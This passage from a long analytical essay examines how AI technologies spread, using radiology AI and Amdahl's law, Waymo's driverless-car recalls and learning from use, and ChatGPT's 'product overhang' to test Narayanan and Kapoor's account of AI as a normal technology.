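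Payment rules are stricter still. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee, however accurate the AI was.

### The share of the job that AI speeds up

Even without these rules, faster reading would speed up only part of a radiologist's job. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

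1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The untouched work still takes time 1 − s, and the time for the rest shrinks from s to s/k.

Estimates of s vary a lot. Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, had an observer follow 14 radiologists through their working days at three Canadian hospitals. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. Much of the rest went on planning and supervising scans, advising other doctors and performing procedures. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, combined this study with another and arrived at 66.7%, but that figure includes time spent on procedures as well as interpretation. He also tried 80%, because both studies overrepresented teaching hospitals, where radiologists have more duties besides interpreting images.

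| Share of time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.4% | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| 66.7% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

With the lowest share, 100 hours of work would still take 64 hours if reading were instant. Going from AI that reads ten times as fast to AI that reads instantly saves very little extra time, as we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. With the highest share, the same improvement matters a good deal. A commenter on Mousa's article notes that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so for them s may be close to 100%.

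The factor k can also be less than one. In Hardner's *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to decide which detections are false. If radiologists read at 90% of their old speed and reading makes up 36.4% of the job, the whole job takes about 4% longer.

Langlotz went through radiologists' work task by task and projected that AI could cut their hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14 to 49%. Most of the saving would come from AI drafting reports and clearing normal X-rays and mammograms by itself. He had to guess many of the inputs, and he regards the results as the upper end of what is likely.

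Langlotz nevertheless considers job losses unlikely, because he expects growth in the number of scans to more than make up for the hours saved. Imaging would have to grow by 49% in five years to offset a 33% cut in hours, but the number of CT, MRI and similar scans has nearly doubled in a decade, or about 40% every five years. His conclusion therefore seems to depend on hospitals adopting only some of the tools, or on the present shortage of radiologists being large enough to cover the difference.

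History suggests that faster reading increases demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors who could get results sooner ordered more scans, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

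Narayanan has a more basic doubt about this kind of calculation. He notes in his slides that the profession's projected growth does not seem to come from any identified ability at which radiologists outperform AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. For instance, taking responsibility for a diagnosis does not occupy a separate part of a radiologist's day, so someone timing the radiologist's tasks would not record it.

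### Tools that spread faster

The same hospitals have adopted other kinds of AI quickly. An AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. The Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in northern California, introduced one in October 2023. Within ten weeks, 3,442 doctors had used it in about 303,000 consultations. The doctors could keep working much as before, and software that only documents a visit generally needs no FDA authorisation.

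Radiologists have adopted similar writing tools. Rad AI, a company founded in 2018, sells software that drafts the conclusions of a report from the radiologist's findings. One of its founders says the software saves close to an hour per shift. The company expects its reporting products to reach 20% of the American market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). Even half that share would be large for a product of this age.

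Foundation models may extend this from the conclusions to the whole report. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to its First Read software, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts the report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That status speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorise sales. Another tool, already cleared, checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026).

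A narrow device raises k for a few kinds of scan, whereas a general model could raise s by also summarising patients' histories and planning scans. If AI doubles the speed of the work it affects, raising s from 36.4% to 66.7% makes the whole job 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.22 times, which is nearly as good as instant reading with the smaller share. Hospitals might then need fewer devices, and the FDA's count could stop growing while AI became more useful.

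### How much of the delay is regulation?

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* attributes radiologists' job security largely to the law. It argues that people have little to fear from automation if their customers may not legally hire anyone else and their replacements would probably be sued. This is largely right for fully autonomous reading in the United States, where the payment rule alone would keep a radiologist involved even if the AI never made a mistake.

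Regulation is a poor explanation for the slow spread of assistive tools. The FDA had authorised hundreds of them by 2024, yet about half of radiologists still used none, though no law stopped them. Many of the tools covered too few scans to be worth the trouble, or added false alarms to a busy day. Official policy can also speed adoption. Medicare's $7 payment helped to spread mammography software that did not work.

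Diagnostic AI would probably spread more slowly than AI scribes even under identical rules, because its errors are more dangerous and checking its results takes away much of the time it saves. A doctor who was in the room can quickly spot a mistake in a scribe's notes, but a radiologist who wants to know whether the AI has missed a tumour has to read the scan again. The success of scribes therefore doesn't prove that regulation is what holds diagnostic AI back.

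Radiology therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but much of the delay came from products that were not yet good enough and from the time it took to test them. Most office work faces no comparable legal barriers. At Facebook and Instagram, where no licensed professional has to sign each decision, machines make more than 90% of the decisions about which posts to remove.

Europe may soon provide a clearer test of what has held back autonomous reading. In September 2026 the company Vara received certification for software that can report normal screening mammograms in 32 countries without a radiologist looking at them. If screening programmes adopt it quickly, regulation was probably the main obstacle. If they keep paying radiologists to read those scans, the cause is more likely to be liability, habit or doubts about the software.

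## Driverless cars: when use feeds back into invention

Makers of driverless cars have to keep changing their product while people ride in it, because some of what a car must handle turns up only on public roads. A company that makes radiology software, by contrast, can train a model on stored images and finish most of its work before any hospital uses it. Critics of stage models say that feedback from use is normal, and that invention, innovation and diffusion therefore do not happen in sequence.

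### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best entrant drove just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and six finished a course with traffic in 2007. Google began a driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the 2005 race. It turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

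Waymo started a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. Sixteen years had passed since the first race, and for nearly all of that time the public had no product to adopt. A car that drives well on most days still can't operate without a human driver, so the capability-reliability gap delayed the product itself.

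eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. Growth was slower, with a little over half a million weekly rides in November 2026, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Measured by distance driven, diffusion has barely begun. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, about one in every 14,000 miles that Americans travel by road.

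Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record on city streets. Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimated human drivers would have had. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for crashes that people never report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an insurer-funded research institute, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can run the same check on its rivals.

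Waymo's comparison is little use for judging freeway driving, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025, and a year later it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), California will lift its ban only when the company shows that it has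 corrected the problem.

By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually fixes with a software update. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them, which an update had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had no software fix for this yet and was keeping its cars off freeways.

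### How service exposes rare failures

Suppose that some hazard comes up once every N miles on average. The probability that a fleet meets it at least once in m miles is:

1 − exp(−m/N)

If a hazard occurs on average once every N miles, a fleet has to drive about 3N miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The rarer the hazard, the more miles the fleet has to drive before its developers even learn that the car handles it badly.

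NBC Bay Area reported in late 2024 that Waymo had driven more than 25 million driverless miles since 2018, an average of roughly 4 million a year. Its fleet now drives roughly 4 million miles a week. The table shows how long a fleet must drive at each rate to have a 95% chance of meeting a hazard.

| The hazard comes up once every | Miles needed | At 4 million miles a year | At 4 million miles a week |
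|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 9 months | 5 days |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 7.5 years | 7.5 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 75 years | 17 months |

A bigger fleet also creates situations that testing with a single car would never reveal. *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot between trips and honked at one another in the middle of the night, keeping the neighbours awake.

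Waymo could have learned faster by putting thousands of cars on the road in 2018, but some of the lessons would have come from fatal accidents. A single serious failure can also end a company's chance to learn. In 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on robotaxis the following year. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites the accident as a warning to the whole industry.

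Waymo's recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, show the process in detail. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted the behaviour of other road users in a new way. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, this feature could treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had the fix by 17 November. There were 12 traffic citations and no collisions in those eight weeks.

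A single event can be enough to prompt a recall. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on more slowly instead of stopping. The same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive when fast roads were at risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. Regulators sometimes start the process themselves. In May 2024 they opened an investigation that included collisions with gates and chains, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers software that predates a November 2024 release.

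Construction zones on freeways have been much harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway works in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, partly because the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. In June Waymo updated every car to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways again in late July. Between 1 October and 9 November there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes.

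Each round of correction took weeks or a few months, even in the cases that went badly. Driverless cars took two decades because they needed many rounds, and because safety limited how much the service could grow from one round to the next.

The constant software changes also weaken the safety statistics. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software may now differ from the version that drove many of the miles in those statistics. The school-bus fault, for example, came from an update to software that already had a long record. An average over hundreds of millions of miles is still informative, but it does not guarantee that the latest release is as safe as the one before.

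### Why chess took only hours

In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman compares Waymo with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules and, by Newman's account, played better than any human in history after three hours of training. Its full nine-hour training run included about 44 million games.

Chess allows this because a computer can reproduce the game exactly. The rules determine every legal move and who has won, so the program can score its own games. Losing a game also does no harm. On the road, nobody can write down all the rules that pedestrians follow, and a mistake may kill someone.

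Newman says a hallmark of a "normal" technology is that progress depends on lessons developers can learn only from actual use, such as those Waymo learns in its field trials. Better technology let driverless cars work in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a loop much like AlphaZero's, but one that took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

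One reader of *Lab vs. Life* objected that the technology wasn't good enough. Teenagers learn to drive with a few tens of hours of practice, so the need for millions of miles comes from the way machines learn rather than from driving itself. A method that learned as efficiently as a teenager would indeed need far fewer rounds of correction. But teenagers start with more than 15 years' experience of how people and objects behave, and they crash much more often than older drivers. No regulator would accept a fleet of thousands of robotaxis that drove like new drivers, so even a car that learned quickly would need millions of miles to show that it was safe.

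### The linear model and its critics

The linear model of innovation runs from basic research to applied research, then to development, then to production and diffusion. People often credit it to Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* made the case for government funding of American research. The historian Benoît Godin disagreed in *The Linear Model of Innovation* (2006), arguing that Bush linked science to economic and social progress but did not set out a sequence of stages.

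In Godin's account, the model developed over about half a century. Scientists distinguished basic from applied research, researchers in business schools added development, and economists added production and diffusion. Godin thinks the model survived criticism largely because governments collected statistics under these headings, and officials found it hard to give up categories they had numbers for. Narayanan's scheme is convenient for the same reason, since each stage has its own kind of evidence.

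The best-known alternative is the chain-linked model, which the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg published in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). Its central chain starts with a possible market, then moves to a first design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally distribution. Research runs alongside the whole chain instead of coming at the start. Designers with a problem turn first to existing knowledge and call for new research only when that is not enough.

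Kline and Rosenberg added several feedback paths. Short ones connect neighbouring steps, such as when a failed test sends engineers back to the design. Longer ones run from users to earlier steps, including the choice of what to build next. Products also feed back into science, because researchers use new instruments and machines. Kline and Rosenberg regarded this feedback as unavoidable, since no designer knows enough to get everything right the first time.

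Rosenberg had already described what developers learn from users in *Inside the Black Box* (1982). Economists knew about "learning by doing", in which a manufacturer gets better at making a product. Rosenberg drew attention to "learning by using", which begins after the sale. For example, airlines had to fly jet engines for years to find out how long they could safely run between overhauls. Some lessons from use changed the design of later aircraft, while others only changed how airlines operated and maintained the ones they had.

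Waymo learned from the flooded road in both ways. It changed how it operated the cars within a day and then began changing the software. An airline that wanted a better design had to buy new aircraft, but Waymo can improve every car it owns in about two weeks. Software therefore makes learning by using much faster, at least once engineers know what to change.

The chain-linked model also helps to show which earlier stages the feedback reaches. Waymo's engineers fixed the school-bus fault by changing which consideration took priority when the car decided whether to move. That is product development, and it probably required no new AI method. Use appears to feed back into innovation routinely, but into invention only when existing methods can't solve a problem. Freeway construction zones may turn out to be such a problem, since the improvements Waymo made in June did not solve it.

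### Does the criticism apply to Narayanan and Kapoor?

Kapoor and Narayanan's slide "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation" gives driverless cars as the example. They therefore do not hold the strict linear model, in which adoption starts only after innovation is complete and so cannot limit it.

The stages can be distinct activities without occurring in a strict order. Kline and Rosenberg dispute the order, but their own diagram still distinguishes research, design, production and distribution, and its feedback paths would make no sense if these were all one activity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limits, which requires the stages to be distinct but not to occur in a strict order.

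Invention, innovation and diffusion are harder to tell apart at Waymo than in a factory of 1900, because one company develops the methods, builds the product and runs the service. A single release can contain both a new prediction method and a fix for a fault that passengers encountered. The stages still take different amounts of time. Waymo needed two weeks in June to update its cars, but passengers waited about another month for freeway rides to start returning, and regulators will decide how long the current ban lasts.

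Feedback creates a different difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their slogan about a speed limit describes only how it slows progress, and it can also speed progress up. Developers learn slowly from a small fleet, which delays the improvements that would let it grow, but a large fleet exposes faults quickly. A prediction of Waymo's rate of learning based on its average mileage between 2018 and 2024 would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty. A product's slow early progress is therefore weak evidence that its later progress will be slow.

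This acceleration may not continue unchecked. As developers deal with the common hazards, the remaining ones are rarer, and a hazard that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many miles to find. A fleet therefore has to keep growing just to find new faults at the same pace, and Waymo's growth in rides has already slowed. More use also leads to faster improvement only while regulators and the public allow it, and California took only a day to end Waymo's access to freeways.

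### Must AI now learn from use?

Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that, for AI in general, learning from the internet is over and now "AI needs to learn by doing." If this means that developers must wait for customers to use each version before they can build a better one, slow adoption would hold back AI in general. Developers have at least three ways to avoid some of the waiting.

Developers of driverless cars can use simulation. Waymo's cars have driven billions of simulated miles, far more than they have driven on roads. In February 2026 the company introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move around in. The simulator can produce events that the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado. Simulation is especially useful after a failure. If a car mishandles a badly placed row of cones, engineers can generate thousands of variations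 of the scene and test a fix on all of them overnight.

Simulation is less useful for discovering which failures to look for. In the flooding incident, the car detected the water but made a poor decision. Engineers could have found this problem beforehand only if they had thought to simulate deep water on a fast road and decided what the car should do. A simulator also has to include realistic people. If its drivers are more polite than real ones, a car may do well in tests and badly in traffic. For these reasons, simulation shortens each round of learning more than it reduces the number of rounds.

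Developers can use synthetic data, which they create rather than record, to fill gaps they already know about. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo network that learned to drive by imitating people. Thirty million examples of real driving were not enough, because good drivers rarely drift off the road or come close to a collision, so the network had little chance to learn how to recover. The researchers altered some examples to put the car in the wrong place, and added made-up collisions so that the network would learn to avoid them. This worked because they knew what was missing and could specify what a good driver would do in those situations.

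Tasks whose answers a computer can check are the most like chess. A proof checker or a set of software tests can mark millions of attempts without any customers, which is one reason AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. The model still learns by doing, as AlphaZero did, but it can do so before anyone adopts it.

The claim is much stronger for work whose results depend on other people or take a long time to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor mention drug testing and economic policy, where the burden experiments place on society limits how fast anyone can learn. Cars fall in between, since simulation covers much, but not all, of driving.

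A lot depends on how well skills transfer from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. Newman notes that proponents of fast progress expect an AI that is extremely good at programming to pick up general abilities, and then to need little feedback in other fields. Waymo provides some evidence of transfer within driving. It spent years on the suburbs of Phoenix, but did not have to repeat those years in each of the 13 areas where it operated by late 2026. The evidence from freeways is less encouraging, because after more than 200 million driverless miles, mostly on city streets, Waymo's cars still drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes.

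## ChatGPT: what an existing model could do before it had a usable product

Waymo had no product to offer the public until its cars could drive without anyone behind the wheel. OpenAI was in nearly the opposite position for most of 2022. Developers could already pay to use models closely related to the one behind ChatGPT, but few other people had heard of them. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page where anyone could type a question, and a million people tried it within five days.

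### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from the internet, so someone who typed a question might get an answer or a list of similar questions. Developers used GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's chief executive calls the API the company's first product in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*.

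OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. They also ranked alternative responses, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which response people would prefer. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-3 to produce responses that the second model scored highly.

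The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this extra training, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Yet people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT still did better when OpenAI added wording to GPT-3's prompts to make it follow instructions. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original training, so OpenAI thought it mostly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had.

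OpenAI finished training a newer series of models, GPT-3.5, in early 2022. Its *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* offered developers one of them, text-davinci-002, as simply a new version of GPT-3. FindAIList dates that model's release to March 2022. VentureBeat reported that a successor, text-davinci-003, came out the same week as ChatGPT.

| Date | Release | Users | Time before ChatGPT |
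|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Developers | Over 2 years |
| January 2021 | Early instruction-following models, in beta | Developers | Nearly 2 years |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the API's default | Developers | 10 months |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | Developers | 8 months |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | Developers | 2 days |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone, free | |

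In a 2023 interview that Independent Directors Databank reproduces, Altman said ChatGPT's base model had been in the API for about ten months. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said "almost a year". Both figures are slightly too long for GPT-3.5 but about right for InstructGPT.

### What was new in November 2022

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with almost the same method but on slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue.

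Heaven (2023) interviewed four members of the ChatGPT team for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted. Users could also reach a good answer by going back and forth with it.

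But OpenAI changed the model as well as the interface. Liam Fedus, another member of the team, said the conversational data had turned out to have a big positive effect. Putting text-davinci-002, unchanged, on a free web page would have been a cleaner test of the product's contribution. The nearest real comparison is text-davinci-003, which belonged to the same series and was also trained with human feedback. OpenAI released it to developers on the Monday and ChatGPT to everyone on the Wednesday, and only ChatGPT drew a mass audience. The difference must come from some mixture of the dialogue training, the chat window and the price.

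Other companies had already built products on OpenAI's models. Jasper, a writing tool for businesses, passed $75 million in annualised revenue in 2022, according to Aatir, who writes a newsletter on AI products. Altman has said that OpenAI urged developers to build a chat product and that none quite did. Part of the delay came from OpenAI's own policies rather than any difficulty in designing a chat window. OpenAI reviewed developers' applications before they went live and, by some developers' accounts, long prohibited the more interesting kinds of chatbot.

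OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. TechYes (2024) describes a small early test in which about 10% of the group used the chatbot every day, and two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team then spent two weeks preparing the public release, though much of the system already existed. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but one million people used it within five days.

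OpenAI did not become a product company immediately after ChatGPT succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app and eight to release one for Android.

### Product overhang

*Product overhang* is useful capability that models already have but no usable product yet delivers. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, uses the term in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* to describe what he found when he joined the company in September 2024. Coding products at the time mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, and his team suspected the model could do much more. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) reports that within a month he had a prototype, which became the coding tool Claude Code. Cherny told Platformer in 2026 that he still suspected the same of current models.

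People often use "overhang" for other gaps too. Orange Pill Wiki's *Deployment Overhang*, for example, distinguishes deployment overhang from compute and hardware overhangs, but uses the term for both missing products and users who have not learned to use the products they have. The table separates these two gaps.

| Gap | What already exists | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unelicited capability | A model with a hidden ability | Training or prompts that bring it out | GPT-3 before instruction training |
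| Product overhang | A model that can do a task | A product that lets people use it | GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT |
| Unused product | A working product | People who use it, or use it fully | Subscribers who never try a feature they pay for |
| Compute overhang | Spare computing power | A model or method that uses it | A new method that can run at once on chips already installed |

These gaps belong to different stages. Researchers close a gap in elicitation, product designers close a product overhang, and users and their employers have to close the gap between having a product and using it. A compute overhang consists of spare chips rather than existing capability, and later models could arrive quickly and cheaply once somebody finds a way to use the chips. ChatGPT drew on both unelicited capability and product overhang, because OpenAI retrained the model for conversation and built the chat window.

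### The companies' version

By 2025, people in the industry commonly complained that products lagged behind models. *AI Doesn’t Have a Model Problem* quotes Madhu Guru, a product leader for Google's Gemini, who wrote that August that AI had a product problem rather than a model problem. Guru thought most companies were forcing AI into familiar designs when they should have been rethinking the product from scratch.

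OpenAI adopted a related term, "capability overhang", in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, promoted the idea after the World Economic Forum in Davos. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published on 18 January, defines the term as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Three days later, in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) used it for a different gap, between those who take advantage of AI and everybody else.

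OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), released with Osborne's article, tries to measure the overhang. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens ChatGPT used for each Plus subscriber. Reasoning tokens are pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem, so harder requests usually need more of them. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber.

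This ratio is a poor measure of an overhang because it shows how unequally people use ChatGPT, and most services have a few customers who use them far more than the rest do. If every subscriber doubled their use, people would get much more out of the same models, but the ratio would still be seven. It also wouldn't change if OpenAI released a far better model and everyone went on as before. OpenAI concedes that the ratio is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. A more useful figure in the same report is that 19% of active users on the paid business plan had never used data analysis.

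OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in the idea, because it lets a company describe weak demand as a failure to appreciate its technology. The report's remedy is for countries to use more of what OpenAI sells. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments partnerships and training. Cherny and Guru also build products for companies that sell models. These interests do not make them wrong, and Cherny at least acted on his belief and built something people used.

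Evans makes roughly this complaint in *How will OpenAI compete?*. He thinks talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning it does not yet meet a strong need for most of its users. If people cannot think of anything to do with a chatbot today, a better model may not help them, and a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

Evans and OpenAI largely agree on the facts but put the delay in different stages. In its reports for governments, OpenAI puts it mostly in diffusion, because people already have the tools and must learn to use them. Evans puts it in innovation, because somebody still has to invent the right tools. Simo, OpenAI's product chief, seems to partly agree with him, writing in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that intelligence alone won't be enough and that OpenAI has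 to make it useful through better products.

### Measuring an overhang

An experimenter can measure a product overhang by holding the model fixed and changing everything around it. Let S(m, p) be the share of tasks people complete with model m and product p. The overhang is then:

S(m, p\*) − S(m, p0)

Here p0 is the best product now available and p\* is the best one anybody could build around the same model. Nobody knows p\*, so an experimenter has to use the best alternative anyone has tried in its place. If that alternative does better than p0, there was an overhang, but if it doesn't, that may only mean nobody has had the right idea.

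Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. An agent combines a model with a *harness*, or scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results on a set of software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the harness. That 20-point difference is almost as large as the gain from replacing the model with the later Claude Opus 4 in a single harness, which raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

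*ReCreate* (2026) tested one model in five harnesses designed by people. The model solved 147 problems in the best harness and 184 across all five, so it could solve 37 problems that it had failed in the best one. Some of those 37 may be due to luck. A model with an even chance of solving each of 100 problems on every try would solve about 50 in one run and about 97 across five runs, even in the same harness. Comparing the five harnesses with five runs of the best one would show how much of the gain came from using different harnesses.

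Better instructions can also help when the agent already has everything it needs. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the guidance and control logic. Performance improved without new facts about the task or new general-purpose tools, because agents often fail to use what they have well. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) took the sensible precautions of inspecting the finished work instead of accepting the agent's own report, and of recording which tools the agent used as well as which ones it had.

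The harness seems to matter less with recent models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across harnesses, and some of that difference may come from mixing two versions of the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) found that one model performed well in eight configurations, though the model's developers had a reason to want that result.

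*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger test of three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. One harness gave the model a single tool for running commands and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing, with no time limit. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7% and the task itself 32%. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. If about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variation corresponds to typical differences of about 3 percentage points between harnesses, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. One model also did 6 to 8 points worse in one harness than in the other two.

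Better models may need less help, in which case progress in methods closes part of the overhang without anyone designing a new product. Harness designers may also have copied one another's best ideas, leaving fewer bad harnesses to compare.

These tests would probably have missed the overhang that ChatGPT revealed. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks, so anyone comparing scores in 2022 would have found almost no difference. ChatGPT's main advantage was that ordinary people could use it. A better test would randomly assign people to a plain API or a finished product built on the same model, then compare how much work each group completed and how many people in each were still using it a month later.

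### Slow products and sudden effects

ChatGPT supports Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of methods from products. The capability had existed for months, but almost nobody outside the software business benefited from it until it was available in a product. Observers who knew only the benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect anything unusual on 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

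The same history makes it harder to forecast steady change. With an overhang, effects can jump without a new model, as soon as somebody finds the right product. OpenAI's employees knew the model better than anyone and still underestimated use of ChatGPT in its first week by a factor of ten or more. A forecaster who extrapolated from the growth of API use in October 2022 would have done no better. As with Waymo, slow progress so far is weak evidence about the following year, unless the forecaster knows roughly how large the overhang is.

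The delay was also short, at eight or ten months, and the final preparations took two weeks. Factory owners took two decades to move from the first reliable motors to new factory designs. If most product overhangs are like this one, the product stage can hardly account for a delay of decades. Such a delay would have to come from diffusion, and a jump in the number of users does not show that organisations have changed how they work. A new product also cannot let people do more than the existing model is capable of.

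### The dispute over 100 million users

ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within about two months. A widely shared chart shows that Instagram, Spotify, Netflix and others took much longer, and many people cite it as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart irrelevant to the speed of diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that social networks start slowly because they are of little use until others join. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads was then somewhat disappointing. Curious people can try a website within two months, but they need longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT apparently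 grew only from 100 million to 200 million users over the following year.

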